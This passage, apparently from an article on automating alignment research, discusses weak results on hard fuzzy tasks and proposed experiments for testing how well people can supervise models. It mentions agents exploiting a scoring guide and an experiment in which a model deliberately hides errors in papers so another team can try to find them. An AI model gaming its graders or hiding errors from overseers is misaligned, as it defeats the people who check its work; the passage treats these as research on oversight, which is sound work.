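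There is little direct evidence that either approach works, and the clearest report is discouraging. Leike's team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 and doesn't really know why. Its best guess is that the tasks for which it had reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve a model's reasoning couldn't help. If so, the lack of progress is better evidence about those tasks than about whether training can work. Leike suggests collecting examples of good research taste to train on, or writing a detailed scoring guide and revising it whenever agents find a way to exploit it. The company employee who replied to Greenblatt thinks too few safety researchers are working directly on automating alignment research, and suggests building more training environments like the one in the weak-to-strong study. Another reader doubted that such environments would help directly.

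Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that work around the lack of known correct answers. Researchers could choose questions that only specialists can answer, and test whether non-specialists reach the right answers when they use a particular method to supervise a model. They could also use research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that the researchers know the outcome but the model doesn't. In a third experiment, one team would have a model hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with help from agents.

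These experiments could show which methods of supervision fail and roughly how many errors each one misses. A success would be harder to interpret. If a biologist can use a method to supervise a model's work in physics, the method can make up for knowledge that physicists have and the biologist lacks. But this test is a proxy for questions that no expert can answer, and researchers would again have to judge whether the method would work on those.
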